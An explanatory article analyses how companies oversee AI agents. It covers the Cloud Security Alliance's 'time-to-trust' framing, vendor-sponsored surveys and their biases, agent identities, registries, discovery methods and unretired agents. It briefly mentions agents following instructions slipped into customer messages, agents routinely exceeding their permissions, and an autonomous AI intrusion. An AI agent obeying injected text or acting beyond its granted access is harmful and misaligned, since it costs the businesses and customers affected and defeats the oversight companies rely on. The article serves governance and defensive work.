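# The visibility gap and "time-to-trust": how companies grant autonomy to AI agents

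## AI agents in companies and the surveys about them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions toward a goal and carry them out in other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort security alerts and automate office tasks. Many have trouble keeping track of their agents. The visibility gap is the difference between the agents a company runs and those it knows about and can follow. In February 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2026), an industry non-profit, gave the name "time-to-trust" to the phase in which companies want autonomous agents but still lack the means to oversee them. Much of the public evidence about that phase comes from surveys that security vendors paid for, so it helps to know how CSA and its sponsors made them.

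An online shop might use an AI agent to read support tickets and issue refunds. Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent's program gives a language model the ticket, the shop's refund policy and a list of possible actions: look up an order, ask the customer a question, refund a payment or pass the ticket to a clerk. The model chooses an action, such as looking up the order. The program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the customer gets a refund or the ticket goes to a clerk.

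A chatbot built on the same model could only write text, such as an explanation of how refunds work, and a clerk would still have to send the money. A fixed script can send money, but a programmer wrote every step beforehand (if the warehouse has scanned the return and the price is under $50, refund it), so anyone who reads the script knows what it will do. The agent's steps depend on how the model interprets each ticket. It can therefore handle a broken lamp that the warehouse will never scan, but it can also refund the wrong order or follow an instruction that a dishonest customer slipped into the message.

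An agent's autonomy is how far it may act without a person approving the action first, and the company sets it. The shop could let the agent issue refunds under $50 on its own and require a clerk's approval for larger ones.

Agents of this kind are common among the companies that answer surveys about them. In a January 2026 CSA survey of IT and security staff, conducted for the security vendor Aembit, 67% of organisations had task-automation agents, and about half used agents for each of research, programming and security monitoring (Baron, 2026). In another CSA survey, for the vendor Zenity, 34% of respondents reported agents in customer service, where the refund agent would work (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 5% of surveyed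 companies use a single agent platform, 44% use two or three and 43% use four or more.

Counts of agents are much less reliable, because people disagree about what to count. In the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey behind the "time-to-trust" announcement, 58% of respondents estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and the CSA remarked that the answers reflect confusion over what an "autonomous AI agent" is. One respondent may count every chat assistant that can search a document store, while another may count only programs that can change something. In the Aembit survey, 63% agreed that teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently. In Baron's figures, 18% of respondents said they used no agents at all, but only 15% said that agents were not used in production, even though the second group should include everyone in the first. Respondents probably read the two questions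 differently.

### Identities, credentials and permissions

The refund agent needs access to at least three systems: the helpdesk, the order database and the payment system. Each system first verifies the agent's identity, a step called authentication. This relies on a credential, which is a secret such as a password or an API key (a long string that a program sends with each request). The next step is authorisation, in which the system checks what that identity is permitted to do. For example, the agent's account may be allowed to read orders and refund up to $50, but not to change a customer's bank details. Identity and access management (IAM) systems handle both steps across a company.

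Identity and access management (IAM) was developed for employees, who log in and work under a job title, and for ordinary programs, which do the same thing every time. An agent fits neither pattern well because it acts on behalf of people but runs continuously, without a person specifying each step. Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don’t follow the same rules* (2026) describes companies as unsure whether to treat agents as machine identities, as something like human users, or as something in between.

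In practice a company has four main options for the refund agent:

- It can give the agent an identity of its own. The payment log then names the agent, and an administrator can cut its permissions without touching anything else.
- It can use a workload identity, which belongs to the application the agent runs in. This works about as well if the application contains one agent, and less well if it contains six.
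- It can put the agent on a shared service account that other programs also use, in which case the log shows a refund from "support-service" and leaves open which program sent it.
- It can let the agent work under an employee's account. If that employee is the head of support and can refund $5,000, so can the agent.

Respondents to the Aembit survey could select several of these methods as typical for them. They most often picked workload identities (52%), followed by shared accounts (43%), dedicated agent identities (36%) and human users' identities (31%), while 12% did not know. Baron puts these numbers under a heading that claims most AI agents borrow an identity. The data don't establish this, because the question counted the respondents who use each method rather than the agents. A company with two hundred agents on dedicated identities and one on a shared account would select both methods.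 The answers do support the conclusion that borrowing is common and that many companies mix methods.

Permissions follow a similar pattern. Only 18% of the Aembit respondents said that an agent's access is based on its own permissions. Another 23% said it is based on the permissions of the person making the request, 25% said it is based on predefined rules or automation logic, 11% said it relies on a shared account, and 16% were unsure.

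Agents often use old-fashioned credentials. In the earlier survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. A static key stays valid until someone changes it, so a copy that leaks from the refund agent's settings in March may still open the payment system in October. Replacing keys regularly ("rotation") limits the damage, but a third of the Aembit respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced agents' keys. Unsurprisingly, only 18% of respondents in the earlier survey said they were highly confident that their IAM systems could manage agent identities. Another 35% were moderately confident, 29% slightly confident, and the remaining 18% not at all confident or unsure.

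### How CSA makes its surveys

CSA promotes good practice in cloud security, and its members include practitioners, corporations and professional associations. Surveys are one of its main activities. For each of the four most relevant here, a vendor commissioned and paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with CSA's research analysts. CSA then ran the survey online among IT and security professionals, and its analysts analysed and interpreted the answers.

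Strata Identity, Aembit, Token Security and Zenity sponsored the surveys, and CSA announced the results between February and April 2026. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of respondents.

| Sponsor | Report | Answers collected | Respondents | Announced | Sampling error if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata Identity | *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* | September and October 2025 | 285 | 5 February 2026 | ±5.8 points |
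| Aembit | the report by Baron | January 2026 | 228 | 24 March 2026 | ±6.5 points |
| Zenity | *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* | September and November 2025 | 445 | 16 April 2026 | ±4.6 points |
| Token Security | *Autonomous but Not Controlled* | January 2026 | 418 | 21 April 2026 | ±4.8 points |

"September and November" is CSA's own wording for the Zenity survey. It could mean two rounds of questions or one long one.

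CSA has since published little that would update these. Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance as Autonomous Systems* (2026) announced a survey on 9 June, but it covers only the financial sector. THE Journal's *CSA Names Identity, AI Top Cloud Threats* (2026) reported a ranking of cloud threats that a CSA working group released in August, based on input from 507 security professionals. Identity and access management came first and two AI-related issues entered the list, but the ranking covers cloud security in general. Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Publications* lists no title from late July to early November 2026 that mentions another survey about agents. The newest answers in the table therefore date from January 2026, six months before the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face that CSA calls the first publicly documented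 autonomous AI attack, and respondents might well answer differently today.

### Sampling error and self-selection

If CSA had drawn its respondents at random from all companies, the error would be easy to state. For a share $p$ among $n$ respondents, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is widest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 5.8 percentage points either way for the 285 respondents of the Strata survey. For the 18% who were highly confident in their IAM, it would be about 4.5 points. Comparing two surveys combines their errors, so a difference between the Zenity and Token Security surveys would have to exceed roughly 6.7 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The shares of respondents reporting a security incident with an agent, 47% in one and 65% in the other, differ by 18 points, which is probably not due to chance alone.

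But the samples are not random, because the respondents chose to take part. CSA's website has a banner inviting any visitor to take a short survey on third-party risk. If CSA recruited for the agent surveys in a similar way, the respondents were people who follow a cloud-security organisation and wanted to give their views on agents. Baron's account of the method includes neither the response rate nor the number of people invited.

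A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30% of companies have had an incident with an agent, and that staff at those companies are twice as likely to fill in a survey about agent security, because the subject is on their minds. The share in the sample is then

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{2 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 46\%$$

The error is 16 points, and more respondents would not shrink it. With 10,000 answers the result would still be 46%, but the smaller margin of error would make it look more reliable. The bias could also run the other way. Staff at a company that has never looked for its agents have little to report and may skip the questionnaire, in which case the survey would make companies look better informed than they are. No one can compute the real uncertainty without knowing who declined to answer, so the margins in the table are best treated as minimums.

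Agreement between the surveys is weaker support than it looks. In the Strata survey, 18% of respondents were highly confident, and in the Aembit survey, 17% were very confident that their agents had clear identities and properly limited access. The similarity makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't correct for any bias the samples share. Some people may also have answered more than one of the surveys, since Strata and Zenity both ran theirs in September 2025 and the other two both ran in January. It would therefore be a mistake to add the four samples together and report 1,376 respondents.

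CSA usually reports its results as percentages "of organizations", but individuals filled in the forms, and an individual in a large firm sees only part of it. Some of the many "unsure" answers therefore come from employees who would have had to ask a colleague, while others come from companies where nobody knows the answer.

### What the sponsors sell

Strata Identity sells software that joins a company's separate identity systems and manages people and agents through one layer. Its survey included a question about whether existing IAM can cope with agents, and a "no" is a reason to buy Strata's software. In the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement, Strata's chief executive concluded that identity must become "orchestrated", the word Strata uses for its own product. Aembit sells access management for agents and other software, including automatic handling of credentials. Its questionnaire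 covered how often companies replace credentials and how many days of engineering it takes to authenticate a typical agent, a figure that would help sell Aembit's product.

In each survey, the headline problem is the one the sponsor's product addresses. Token Security's product finds agents across a company and manages them over their lifetime. Its survey, reported by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), covered previously unknown agents and formal procedures for retiring old ones. Zenity sells monitoring, detection and response for running agents, and asked how often agents exceed their permissions and how long companies take to notice and react.

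Sponsors influence which subjects get a question and how the question is worded. This doesn't make the answers false, but CSA's control over the analysis can't undo it. Agree-or-disagree items are the most vulnerable, since people tend to agree with the statements they are shown. In the Aembit survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but 53% agreed only "somewhat". The questionnaire also included statements that flatter companies, and 64% agreed with the statement that their policies distinguish agents from human users. Not every answer suited the sponsor. When asked what would most help them use more agents safely, respondents most often chose real-time visibility (52%), compared with 32% for short-lived access for single tasks and 30% for standard ways for agents to authenticate. The last two are arguably closer to Aembit's business.

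The sponsors' marketing is less reliable than the surveys. Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents* states that "most" organisations use four or more agent platforms, but CSA's figure is 43%. Zenity's chief executive said that agents routinely exceed their permissions at 9 in 10 organisations. He seems to have counted every answer except the 8% for "never", including the 53% that CSA reports for "occasionally or sometimes". Strata Identity's download page, *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026), describes the IT and security professionals who answered the survey as "security leaders". CSA's own releases are closer to the data, although the one for Token Security describes 82% as "nearly all organizations".

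## What "time-to-trust" means and claims

The phrase "time-to-trust" comes from *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) report on the Strata survey, released on 4 February. CSA's summary of the report describes a phase in which organisations balance innovation with caution, a description that would fit almost any new technology. CSA's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), released on 24 February, is more definite. It states that full autonomy "is still the goal", but that most organisations are still building the visibility, auditability and control they need to reach it.

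CSA uses "time-to-trust" for a phase that companies pass through, despite the name's suggestion of a length of time. Neither the summary nor the article gives a number of months or a test for when a company has left the phase. A company that has a complete registry of its agents but can trace their actions in only half of its systems might be in the phase or past it. This makes the claim hard to refute, since any company with less than perfect oversight can count as an example.

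### Gartner's earlier definition

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, had already used the phrase for something a company can measure in weeks. Bigeye's *Critical Metrics for AI Trust* (2026), by a vendor of data and AI monitoring, cites a Gartner note of 24 July 2025, for which analysts interviewed 24 vendors of AI agents. According to Delinea's *From human approval to governed autonomy* (2026), by a vendor of identity security, Gartner defines time-to-trust as the time it takes to reduce human approval to a threshold that the company chose beforehand. If $h(t)$ is the share of an agent's actions that need approval $t$ weeks after launch, and $h^*$ is the threshold, then

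$$T = \min\{t : h(t) \le h^*\}$$

Suppose clerks at the online shop approve every refund when the agent starts work, and the head of support sets the threshold at 20% of refunds needing approval. After six weeks with few corrections, she lets refunds under $20 go through without a clerk, and the share needing approval falls to 60%. In week 14 she raises the limit to $50 and the share falls to 18%, so the time-to-trust is 14 weeks. The threshold can be above zero. According to Delinea, Gartner holds that full autonomy is rarely the goal and that many tasks will always keep some human oversight. Trust can also fall, for instance when the task becomes more complex, and the company then needs more time to rebuild it.

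Bigeye reports that only one of the 24 vendors had a framework for tracking the technical factors behind time-to-trust, which are an agent's accuracy, its repeatability and the complexity of the work.

CSA's article and press release don't mention Gartner, so it is unclear whether CSA borrowed the phrase. Neither reports an interval of the kind Gartner defined. A survey that questions each respondent once is poorly suited to measuring that interval, because the calculation needs approval rates from several dates.

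### The argument behind the phrase

CSA doesn't set out a formal argument, but its article contains these premises:

1. Companies want their agents to become fully autonomous.
2. Safe autonomy requires visibility, auditability and control.
3. Most companies lack them.
4. Companies use human approval to make up for the lack.
5. Human approval doesn't scale to large numbers of agents.

The conclusion is that companies have to build the missing mechanisms before they grant agents autonomy. The Strata survey measured how many companies lack some of those mechanisms and how highly they value human approval. The rest of the argument comes from CSA: the goal of full autonomy, the requirements for safety, the reason companies value approval, and the claim that approval doesn't scale.

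"Has to wait" follows fairly well from the premises if it is meant as advice. If it describes what companies do, it also assumes that they don't grant autonomy they can't oversee, which the Cloud Security Alliance's figures don't establish. In the same survey, 40% of organisations already had agents in production and another 31% were running pilots or tests. Strata Identity maintains that companies without proper visibility delay production and keep agents on low-risk work. The survey figures and Strata's claim could both be true if the agents in production do mostly low-risk work, but companies may also have agents in production that nobody properly oversees.

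### Whether companies want full autonomy

CSA's press release and article report no question about how much autonomy companies ultimately want, and other evidence suggests that many don't want full autonomy. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in May and June 2025. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, although 75% were piloting or deploying some kind of agent or had already done so. Baumann's *Human in the Loop* relays a finding from a 2026 Gartner conference that organisations prefer AI that supports human decisions to AI that automates them, by two to one. CSA's chief executive also considers full autonomy unfit for companies today.

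Much of this disagreement may come from the word "full". Gartner's survey announcement describes fully autonomous agents as tools that do not require human oversight. CSA expects companies to build visibility, auditability and control on the way to full autonomy, so people would presumably still watch the agents afterwards. A head of support who wants the refund agent to pay customers without a clerk, but with a complete log and an off switch, might answer "no" to Gartner and "yes" to CSA.

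The 15% may also reflect worry more than preference. Gartner attributes this to respondents' doubts about their own readiness and about vendors' security, governance and protection against hallucination (language models making things up). Only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance structures for agents. Companies that hold back for these reasons fit CSA's description fairly well.

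Gartner's more recent advice on full autonomy is mixed. *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026) warns technology chief executives that they may lose customers if they promised fully autonomous agents, because buyers are now comparing the human oversight that remains with the staff cuts they expected. Those buyers apparently wanted something close to full autonomy. *The AI Agent Reality Check* (2026) recommends starting with work where errors do little harm and building toward full autonomy from there.

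CSA could more safely assume only that companies want to give agents more autonomy than they do now, and the rest of its argument would work just as well.

### Whether safe autonomy needs oversight

The claim that safe autonomy requires visibility, auditability and control seems false for some agents, and no survey of companies' habits could confirm it. Suppose the shop has a second agent that looks for faults in its website by placing thousands of fake orders every night and listing the pages that break. It works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the site with invented customers and no connection to the payment system or the internet. Nobody needs to approve or record its clicks, because the worst it can do is produce a useless list.

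Gartner (2026) also distinguishes an agent's ability to act from the scope of access a company grants it, and expects most failures to occur where companies don't tell the two apart. For example, the website tester can act freely but has almost no access, while an agent that sends payments only after a clerk approves them has little freedom but does have access to money.

In CSA's defence, isolation is a form of control, so the sandbox reduces the need for visibility and auditability but still depends on control. Someone also has to verify that the isolation works. If a programmer accidentally leaves a live payment key in the copied site, the sandbox will look normal until a real customer gets a bill. And most of the work that companies want from agents involves real systems. A refund agent, for example, needs access to the payment system.

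So the requirement holds best for agents that can reach money, private data or running systems, and the others need less oversight. Gartner's recommendations follow this pattern. It recommends usage logs and limited data access for agents that only read, and continuous monitoring and automatic shut-off for agents that act alone. Gartner also warns that heavy controls on simple agents slow delivery and encourage staff to build agents without the company's knowledge. If so, a company that demands full oversight of every agent could widen its own visibility gap.

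### Missing oversight and human approval

CSA's best-supported claim is that most companies lack the mechanisms. In the Strata survey, 21% had a real-time registry, and 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all environments. But whether "most" is accurate depends on how strict the standard is. 53% had some kind of registry, including those not updated in real time, and 74% could trace actions in at least some environments.

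There is a decent case for the strict standard, because an incomplete registry is likely to leave out the agents that nobody told the security team about. Traceability also appears to be poor. The Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA) *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* reports that most organisations in the Aembit survey would struggle to tell from their records whether an agent or an employee had done something. There is less evidence on control, because CSA's article has figures on registries, tracing and approval but none on whether companies can stop a running agent.

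The claim that approval fills the gap is partly an inference. In the survey, 68% rated human approval of agents' actions as essential or very important, and Cloud Security Alliance explains this as compensation for weak visibility. A simpler explanation is the stakes, since respondents wanted approval for access to sensitive data, system changes, payments and new permissions. Many companies also require a second signature when employees do these things, even if they can see clearly what those employees are doing. In the Token Security survey, Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier actions, which looks like a response to the stakes. Help Net Security interprets the Strata answers as limited trust in agents when the stakes are high, which fits either explanation.

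The Strata data could help settle the question. If companies use approval to compensate for poor visibility, those with good tracing should value approval less than those with poor tracing. CSA asked about both tracing and approval, but its article and press release don't compare the two groups. The two motives can also work together. A company that could spot a wrong payment within a minute and reverse it would have less reason to require approval beforehand, even for a large sum.

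Companies may also value approval without having it in place. Strata Identity states that they lack the technical means to insert approvals where their policies call for them. Strata has a commercial interest in saying this, but if it is right, approval often does not fill the visibility gap at all.

CSA is surely right about scaling if a person has to approve every action, but companies can require less than that. Baumann recommends approval only at the points where an error would do the most damage, and the shop's $50 limit is a simple version of this. The clerks' workload then depends on the number of large refunds, and the agent can handle any number of small ones without approval.

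Selective approval helps only while risky actions stay rare. A company that adds agents will probably add risky actions too, and Gartner warns that approvals can become less reliable when reviewers are rushed or tired, leaving a false sense of safety. Whether selective approval scales therefore depends on the share of agents' actions that are risky. CSA's article doesn't give that share, which must vary a lot between companies.

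### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Even if every premise were true, CSA's list of requirements would oddly leave out how well the agent does its job. A company can have visibility, auditability and control over an agent that does its job badly. This is easy to miss because people use the word "trust" for an attitude, a behaviour and a property.

In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The head of support trusts the refund agent if she expects it to pay the right customers, and relies on it if she lets it pay them without a clerk. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, roughly how well it does the job. Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People tend to rely on a machine where it fails if they trust it too much, and to leave a good machine unused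 if they trust it too little.

Attitude and behaviour often don't match. In December, with half her clerks ill, the head of support may let the agent pay refunds even though she has doubts. In another month she may have no doubts but still require a clerk because the shop's auditor insists.

Gartner's time-to-trust counts approvals, so it measures reliance, and it treats a fall in approvals as a sign of growing trust. But approvals also fall when a manager cuts the team that gives them. Delinea cautions that companies which don't record when and why they removed an approval shorten their time-to-trust informally, often without realising it. A survey respondent who is "highly confident" in an identity system reports an attitude, and neither survey confidence nor time-to-trust measures how good the agents are.

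Two hypothetical shops, Alder and Birch, each handle 1,000 refunds a month. Alder keeps complete logs of its agent, which gets 10% of refunds wrong, while Birch keeps poor logs of its agent, which gets 0.5% wrong. If both shops let their agents act alone, Alder's will make about 100 mistakes a month and Birch's about 5. But by CSA's criteria, Alder is close to leaving the time-to-trust phase and Birch is stuck in it.

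Alder's logs are still valuable, because its manager can see from them that she should keep the clerks. Her trust in the agent is low and well calibrated. She may also find that nearly all the errors involve orders in foreign currencies, in which case she can let the agent handle the other orders alone. She would be wrong to grant it full autonomy just because the logging is finished.

Birch's manager has a good agent and no way to know it. Say he can reconstruct only 30 refunds, and all 30 are correct. If an agent makes errors independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ refunds is

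$$(1-p)^n$$

An agent as bad as Alder's would get through 30 refunds without an error only 4% of the time, so he can be fairly sure his own is better. But an agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong, or 20 a month, would pass the same check 55% of the time. With 300 refunds on record, that chance would drop to 0.2%. The 30 he reconstructed may also be the simplest ones, which would make the agent look better than it is. If he grants autonomy now, it will turn out well, but mostly by luck.

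Logs therefore help a company decide how much to trust an agent, and controls limit the damage when that trust is misplaced. Neither makes the agent more reliable, so the company also needs a record of good performance before it removes approvals. The market-research firm IDC (2026) calls this "earned autonomy" and says the new freedom should cover only the activity the agent has demonstrated. Good results on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. Bigeye calculates that an agent with a 90% chance of completing each step will finish a ten-step task only about 35% of the time. A company that follows IDC's rule would leave the time-to-trust phase one task at a time, and might never leave it for some tasks.

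## Visibility: knowing which agents exist

A company can build a record of good performance only for agents it knows about. Visibility means knowing which agents exist, where they run, who owns them and what they can access. Companies keep this information in an agent registry, which can be anything from a spreadsheet to a service that updates itself.

### What a registry records

The Cloud Security Alliance expects a registry to record which agents exist today, where they run, which systems they can access, what credentials they hold, who approved them, and who owns them now. The online shop's entry for its refund agent might record that it runs in the shop's cloud account, can access the helpdesk, order database and payment system, and holds one API key. The entry might also name the head of support as the person who approved the agent in March and still owns it. The shop would also need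 logs to find out what the agent did last Tuesday.

An approved agent can end up without an owner because people change jobs. If the head of support leaves, the agent keeps paying refunds, but nobody is responsible for noticing when it goes wrong. Microsoft says the registry in Agent 365, its product for managing agents, flags agents whose creators have left the company.

A "real-time" registry updates as agents appear and change, but it may not list every agent. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a registry for agents with an identity from Entra, its IAM service, and for agents that administrators chose to register. It said that unsanctioned agents, which run without the security team's knowledge or permission, would follow "soon". When Microsoft (2026) put Agent 365 on general sale the following May, customers in an early-access programme could detect one kind of local agent on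 Windows devices, the personal assistant OpenClaw. Detection of the coding agent Claude Code was still planned, and automatic import from Amazon's and Google's agent platforms was in preview. A customer using all these features could truthfully say that it had a real-time registry even if half its programmers were running unlisted agents.

### How companies find agents

Every discovery method looks for some trace that an agent leaves, so it misses agents that don't leave that trace.

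**Identity records.** An agent that works in other systems usually needs credentials, so the company can search its identity provider, the service that manages its logins, for API keys, service accounts and OAuth grants. (OAuth lets a user give one application access to data in another without sharing a password.) Nudge Security's *Shadow AI agent discovery methods compared* (2026), a vendor's guide, rates these records as the richest source for a registry, because they can show who authorised the agent, what it can reach and whether its access is still active. But the search misses agents that work under an employee's account or a shared one, which the Aembit survey suggests is common.

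**Platform audits.** Platforms for building agents, such as Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio, keep records of the agents on them. *AI agent discovery*, documentation from the identity vendor Okta, describes how Okta's product collects each agent's owner, status and permissions from these platforms once someone has connected each one. Ordinary business software is harder to audit because an agent may be a new feature that an administrator switches on. Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can’t See* points out that such a feature uses the software's existing access, so it creates no new OAuth grant and no entry in the connection logs.

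**Network scans.** The company can look for traffic to AI services. This can reveal unregistered agents, but encryption hides the content, and Nudge Security notes that an agent's traffic looks the same as that of a person using a chatbot. Scans also miss dormant agents, which send no traffic even if their credentials still work.

**Endpoint scans.** Security software on employees' computers can report which AI programs run on them. It is good at finding coding agents but often misses anything in the cloud, and it covers only devices the company manages. Browser plugins have a similar limit. Okta's plugin records OAuth grants as employees make them, but only in managed browsers.

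Companies can also search their source code for the software libraries that programmers use to build agents. This can find an agent before it starts work, but not one that an employee built without writing code. The search also doesn't show what permissions an agent later received.

The following table applies the four main methods to five agents that the online shop might have.

| Agent | Identity records | Platform audit | Network scan | Endpoint scan |
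|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent with its own account, in the shop's cloud | Found | Found if the platform is connected | Found if the shop inspects cloud traffic | Missed |
| Coding agent on a company laptop, under the programmer's login | Missed | Missed | Traffic visible, but resembles a chatbot's | Found |
| AI feature in the helpdesk software | Missed | Found if the software lists its agents | Missed | Missed |
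| Abandoned pilot with a working API key | Found | Found if it is still on a connected platform | Missed | Missed |
| Assistant on an employee's own phone, with a personal account | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The vendors that describe these blind spots also sell products to cover them, but the blind spots follow from how the methods work. The blind spot in the last row is the most difficult, because more scanning of company systems won't help.

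### How many companies keep a registry

In autumn 2025, 53% of Strata respondents had some kind of registry, 21% with real-time updates and 32% without. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. (The figures add up to 102%, presumably because of rounding.) If those with plans had nothing yet, about 40% had no registry when they answered.

Many of the existing registries are scattered across several systems. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 60% used a custom or standalone database, 42% an identity provider, 34% an internal service registry and 17% a third-party agent platform. These add up to 153%, so many organisations must use more than one. This can help, because a database can hold agents that the identity provider misses. But somebody has to work out that "refund-bot" in one list and "support-service" in the other are the same agent, and which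 entry is right when they differ.

A newer survey had better-looking results. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. EMA prepared the report for Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 53% of respondents had an automated, central process for inventorying agents, 18% inventoried them by hand, and 28.2% had only partial visibility.

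Some of the 32% with plans for a registry probably built one between the Strata survey and EMA's report of August 2026, but the difference between the two results doesn't show that registries spread quickly. EMA questioned only larger organisations, and an automated process may run once a month, which wouldn't count as real-time in the Strata survey.

EMA reports that 47% can't reliably inventory their agents, but this includes everyone who does it by hand. Counting manual inventories as unreliable seems too strict for a company with six agents and a careful administrator. It is more reasonable for companies with dozens of agents in production, which Infosecurity Magazine reports are common in the sample. Only 28.2% said outright that they see just some of their agents.

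### Whether the 68% and the 82% contradict each other

In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, but 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. Simko (2026) reports in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* that half of these, or 41% of all respondents, had done so more than once. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) argues that these discoveries contradict the respondents' confidence. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of all respondents must have both reported high confidence and discovered unknown agents.

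Both answers can be true of the same company, since a security team may have found unknown agents when it first used a discovery tool and be justifiably confident now. The headline that 82% "have" unknown agents is also inaccurate, because a team knows about an agent once it has found it. A company that never looks will find nothing, so the respondents who reported no discoveries probably include some of the best-run companies and some of the worst.

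One discovery is also a low bar. Suppose a company adds 50 agents in a year, and its security team knows about each from the start with a probability of 97%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one escapes the team is

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$$

Security chiefs at companies with this excellent record could reasonably call their visibility strong, even though most of those companies would have an unknown agent to discover. The question was also broad. Simko, who writes for Token Security, says it covered any agent or "autonomous workflow" that staff had created without security, IT or governance teams knowing.

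Repeated discoveries are more worrying, but they don't prove that a company has poor visibility either. For example, employees might create two unsanctioned agents a week at each of two companies. One company scans every day and finds each agent within a day. The other scans every twelve weeks, by which time 24 unknown agents have accumulated. Both would report multiple discoveries, although the first company almost never has more than one or two unknown agents at a time. The repeated discoveries do show that employees at both companies still create agents without telling anyone, so registration isn't working well even if discovery is.

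The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) is more careful than the press release. It distinguishes operational visibility, a reasonable sense of what is running, from assurance that the company has identified every agent and can control it. Many companies let agents act within limits and step in only when the risk rises, but this doesn't help with an agent that nobody has set limits for. Assurance therefore seems the right standard, though how much a missing agent matters depends on its access. For example, one unknown agent with a key to the payment system is worse than twenty that summarise meetings.

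The wording of the question also matters. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives in six countries, with data finalised in June 2026. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed that they could. The samples differ, but identifying "all" agents is a much stricter standard than having strong visibility, and many of Token Security's 68% might have hesitated to say they met it.

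Okta's survey also provides some evidence against reading the 82% as a sign of good detection. Of the companies that were only beginning to discover their AI use, 25% reported extensive unsanctioned AI, compared with 13% overall. If such reports mostly reflected good detection, they should be more common at companies with mature oversight. This evidence is weak because respondents rated their own maturity and the question covered AI tools in general. Data on how companies found their unknown agents, and how long those agents had been running, would be better evidence. For example, finding an agent in a scheduled scan after two days indicates better detection than finding it after a year because it leaked customer data.

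### Where unsanctioned agents turn up

Respondents to the Token Security survey most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). They also found them in business software with built-in automation (40%) and in workflows made by developers (40%). The Cloud Security Alliance says that employees automate repetitive work in these places, and that creating an agent there can feel like making a shortcut. An employee at the shop who connects an assistant to the order database to save an hour of copying may not think of it as new software that needs approval.

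Such figures partly depend on where companies search. A company that scans its automation servers but not its helpdesk software will find unknown agents only there, on the servers. That 40% could therefore be an underestimate, because features inside business software are less visible.

In the Zenity survey, 54% of respondents reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range wide enough to cover both a company with one such agent and a company with a serious problem. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that unsanctioned agents appear even where the total number of agents is modest. The true numbers are probably higher, because respondents can count only the agents that somebody has noticed. Unsanctioned agents aren't always unknown, though. For example, the head of security may know that the sales team uses an assistant she never approved.

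Even known agents often lack an owner. In the same Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that 76–100% of agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, from 34%, was 26–50%, which would leave at least half of the agents at those companies without one.

### Agents that nobody retired

More companies have a process for creating AI agents than for retiring them. In the Token Security survey, 59% reported clear documentation of their agents' purpose and 68% reviewed permissions, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Simko adds that 52% had a defined process for creating or deploying agents. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring them, and 19% were highly confident that their agents were fully retired once no longer needed.

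To retire the refund agent properly, the shop has to stop the program, revoke its API key, close its accounts in the three systems and update the registry. If a programmer only stops the program, the agent looks retired, but anyone who finds the key can still use it to pay refunds. Usually nothing prompts anyone to do the remaining steps, because the project is over and the people involved have moved on to another.

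Pilots are a likely source of such leftovers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in EMA's survey, about 30% of agent pilots had ended early or stopped indefinitely, and many kept their credentials and production access. Permission reviews could catch some of them, since a reviewer who checks what each key is for should eventually find the abandoned ones. The 21% may therefore understate how many companies clean up in practice. But a review can cover only the agents and keys on the reviewer's list, and an agent that was never listed is unlikely to be formally retired.

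### Estimating the agents nobody has found

A company can compare two scans to estimate how many agents it has missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

Suppose a search of identity records finds 120 agents and a platform audit finds 90, with 60 agents on both lists. Together the scans have found 150 different agents. The audit found 60 of the 120 agents in the identity records, or half. If it also found half of all the agents in the company, then its 90 agents are half of the total:

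$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 90}{60} = 180$$

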